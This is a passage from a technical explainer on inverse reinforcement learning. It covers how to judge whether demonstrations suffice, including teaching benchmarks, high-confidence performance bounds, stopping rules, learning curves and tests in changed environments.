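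An analyst who doesn't know the reward can't use SCOT, because its first step is to solve the problem with the true reward. It is mainly useful as a benchmark, since no learner should expect to ask better questions than a teacher who already knows the reward. Its count is approximate, because the greedy choice in step 5 may select more trips than the minimum. Brown and Niekum found that, on 100 random 10-by-10 grids, risk-based questions came close to this benchmark, while the 2009 entropy rule eventually did no better than random questions.

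People may do some of this selection naturally. Trinh and colleagues asked 11 participants to teach a program two simple tasks, a grid and a driving simulation. The program needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from them than from simulated experts who showed randomly chosen states. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people chose more informative examples. In their simulations, letting the program choose the states reduced the number of demonstrations by only about 13%. The comparison with the participants is rough because their rewards also differed from the simulated ones. Cakmak and Lopes found that instructions based on their algorithm helped people choose better examples.

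A learner can infer more from a demonstration if it knows that the demonstrator is teaching. Suppose the only demonstration on the small grid starts at the bottom middle and avoids the grey cell. An ordinary learner concludes only that g ≥ w. A learner that expects good teaching would also suspect that g is below 3w, since otherwise the teacher would have started at the top right. Brown and Niekum built such a learner, and it learned a simulated ball-sorting task from fewer demonstrations than the standard method. But if the demonstrator was just doing the task, the extra inference would be unjustified.

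### Estimating the loss from the demonstrations

An analyst without a teacher has to judge from the demonstrations whether they are sufficient. The performance bound that Brown and Niekum published in 2017 does this by considering rewards that fit the data. It works in four steps:

1. Sample many rewards, with those that explain the demonstrations better appearing more often.
2. For each sampled reward, calculate how much the learned policy loses compared with the best policy for that reward.
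3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Read off a high percentile, moving slightly further up the list to allow for sampling error.

With 1,000 independent samples, a 95% confidence bound on the 95th percentile is the 961st smallest loss. The 95% confidence covers only the error from using a limited number of samples. If the model is right, the true loss still has about a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th percentile.

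The method can distinguish policies that look alike on simpler measures. Brown and Niekum gave it one 100-step demonstration of safe driving and three policies to compare. The first avoided collisions but preferred the right lane, the second ignored other cars, and the third tried to hit them. The bounds computed from sampled losses were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44, ranking the policies in that order. A bound based only on feature averages ranked the safe policy last, because its lane use differed most from the demonstration's.

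The main weakness is that the bound depends on the assumed level of noise. In one test, the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time. When the learner assumed a nearly perfect demonstrator, its bound was often below the true loss. Assuming more noise gave reliable but looser bounds. A missing feature would cause a similar problem. None of the sampled rewards would include it, so a low bound would not show that the true loss was low.

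### Rules for stopping

Trinh and colleagues turned the performance bound into a stopping rule. Losses in raw reward units are hard to interpret, so they divide by the loss of a policy that acts at random:

(V(best) − V(learned)) / (V(best) − V(random))

The result is 0 for a perfect policy and 1 for a policy no better than random. The program requests another demonstration until a high-confidence bound on this ratio falls below a threshold, such as 0.3. On a 5-by-5 grid with four features, the bound came close to zero after five or six demonstrations.

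They compared this rule with two simpler ones. The convergence rule stops when the learned policy hasn't changed for several demonstrations in a row. The validation rule sets aside every few demonstrations and stops when the policy matches all of those set aside.

The convergence rule often stopped too early, because repetitive demonstrations can leave a policy unchanged even when it is wrong. The validation rule was more accurate but required more demonstrations, partly because those held out for validation weren't used for learning. On the grid and driving tasks, stopping based on the performance bound was nearly always correct and required at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the validation rule. The reduction was even larger on two continuous tasks, a simulated moon landing and steering around lava.

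The pattern was similar with the 11 participants. The table gives the share of states they had to demonstrate before each rule stopped, and their average rating of the final policy out of 5:

| Stopping rule | Grid, states shown | Grid, rating | Driving, states shown | Driving, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance bound | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
| Convergence | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
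| Validation | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

The differences in the number of demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in the ratings were not. About 14% of the participants' actions on the grid and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal. In simulations, the performance bound was right more than 95% of the time until around 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. Stopping too early exceeded 5% of cases once about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

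Passing a small validation set is weak evidence that a policy matches the expert. A policy that is wrong in 10% of the states the expert visits has a 59% chance of matching five independent held-out decisions. It takes 29 matches in a row to rule out an error rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence. Checking again after every new demonstration and stopping at the first pass makes a false pass more likely.

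### Learning curves and changed environments

The analyst can plot a learning curve instead of relying on a single pass-or-fail test, for example by training on 10, 20, 40 and 80 trips and measuring each time how well the trained model predicts the same held-out trips. The held-out set should contain whole trips. Moves within a trip depend on one another, so the test is too easy if moves from one trip appear in both the training and held-out sets.

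A flat curve means that more data of the same kind probably won't improve predictions much, but the predictions may still be poor because the reward lacks a feature or the search is stuck. A noisy expert also limits how accurate any prediction can be. If a taxi driver goes to the airport 80% of the time, even the correct reward predicts only 80% of the choices. With 100 independent held-out decisions, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the analyst could easily miss a real improvement of 2 points. Measuring the probability the model gave to each choice helps, because those probabilities can improve even when the model's most likely choice stays the same.

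Testing a learned reward on held-out trips from the same roads cannot show whether it works only on those roads. The taxi driver's shaped reward, which gave a bonus of 8 for setting off to the airport, predicts an optimal driver's behaviour perfectly until the road closes. The most direct test is therefore to change the environment, plan with the learned reward and compare the planned behaviour with what the expert does there.

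Amin and Singh give an example of how much changing the environment can reveal about an agent's rewards. In one maze, the agent always heads for square x. After a wall moves, it goes out of its way to pass through square y, so y must have some value too. In another maze, the agent prefers y if y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If it still prefers x when x is 10 steps away and y is 4, then at a discount factor of 0.8 the reward at y must be between 21% and 26% of the reward at x.

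This test can only reveal failures under the changes the analyst thinks to try. If a learned reward fails under 5% of possible road closures, testing ten random closures misses the problem 60% of the time. The test also takes more of the expert's time, because the expert has to show or judge the right behaviour in each new environment. The rewards sampled to compute a performance bound can help the analyst choose which changes to test. If they lead to very different plans for some closure, the demonstrations do not determine what the driver would want there.

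### Demonstration counts in experiments

Deep learning experiments typically use between one and a few hundred trajectories. In 2016 Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy to produce behaviour that a second network cannot distinguish from the expert's. Their experiments used as few as one trajectory for balancing a pole and as many as 240 for a simulated humanoid, and measured only the policy's performance. When this training succeeds completely, the second network gives the same score to all the behaviour it is given, so its scores are not a usable reward.

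Most later studies also measure only the policy. They often use few demonstrations, such as five for simulated button pressing in *Generalize and Guide* and 64 trajectories for Li and colleagues' humanoid. Such small numbers are possible partly because the learner can also practise in a simulator. A trajectory may also contain hundreds of decisions, so 64 trajectories can be a large data set. The hard test in *BC-IRL* gives better evidence about the reward, since the reward had to remain useful under new conditions, but it doesn't show that the reward was correct.

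Bajgar and colleagues measured both the policy's loss and the remaining uncertainty about the reward. In the grid with a jail, both of their rules led to an optimal policy within ten chosen trajectories in all 16 test runs. Amin and Singh's maze experiment and the tests of GenPQR measured the error in the reward directly, which was possible because the researchers wrote the true reward themselves. When the demonstrators are human, the true reward is unknown, so Trinh and colleagues asked people to rate the learned behaviour.
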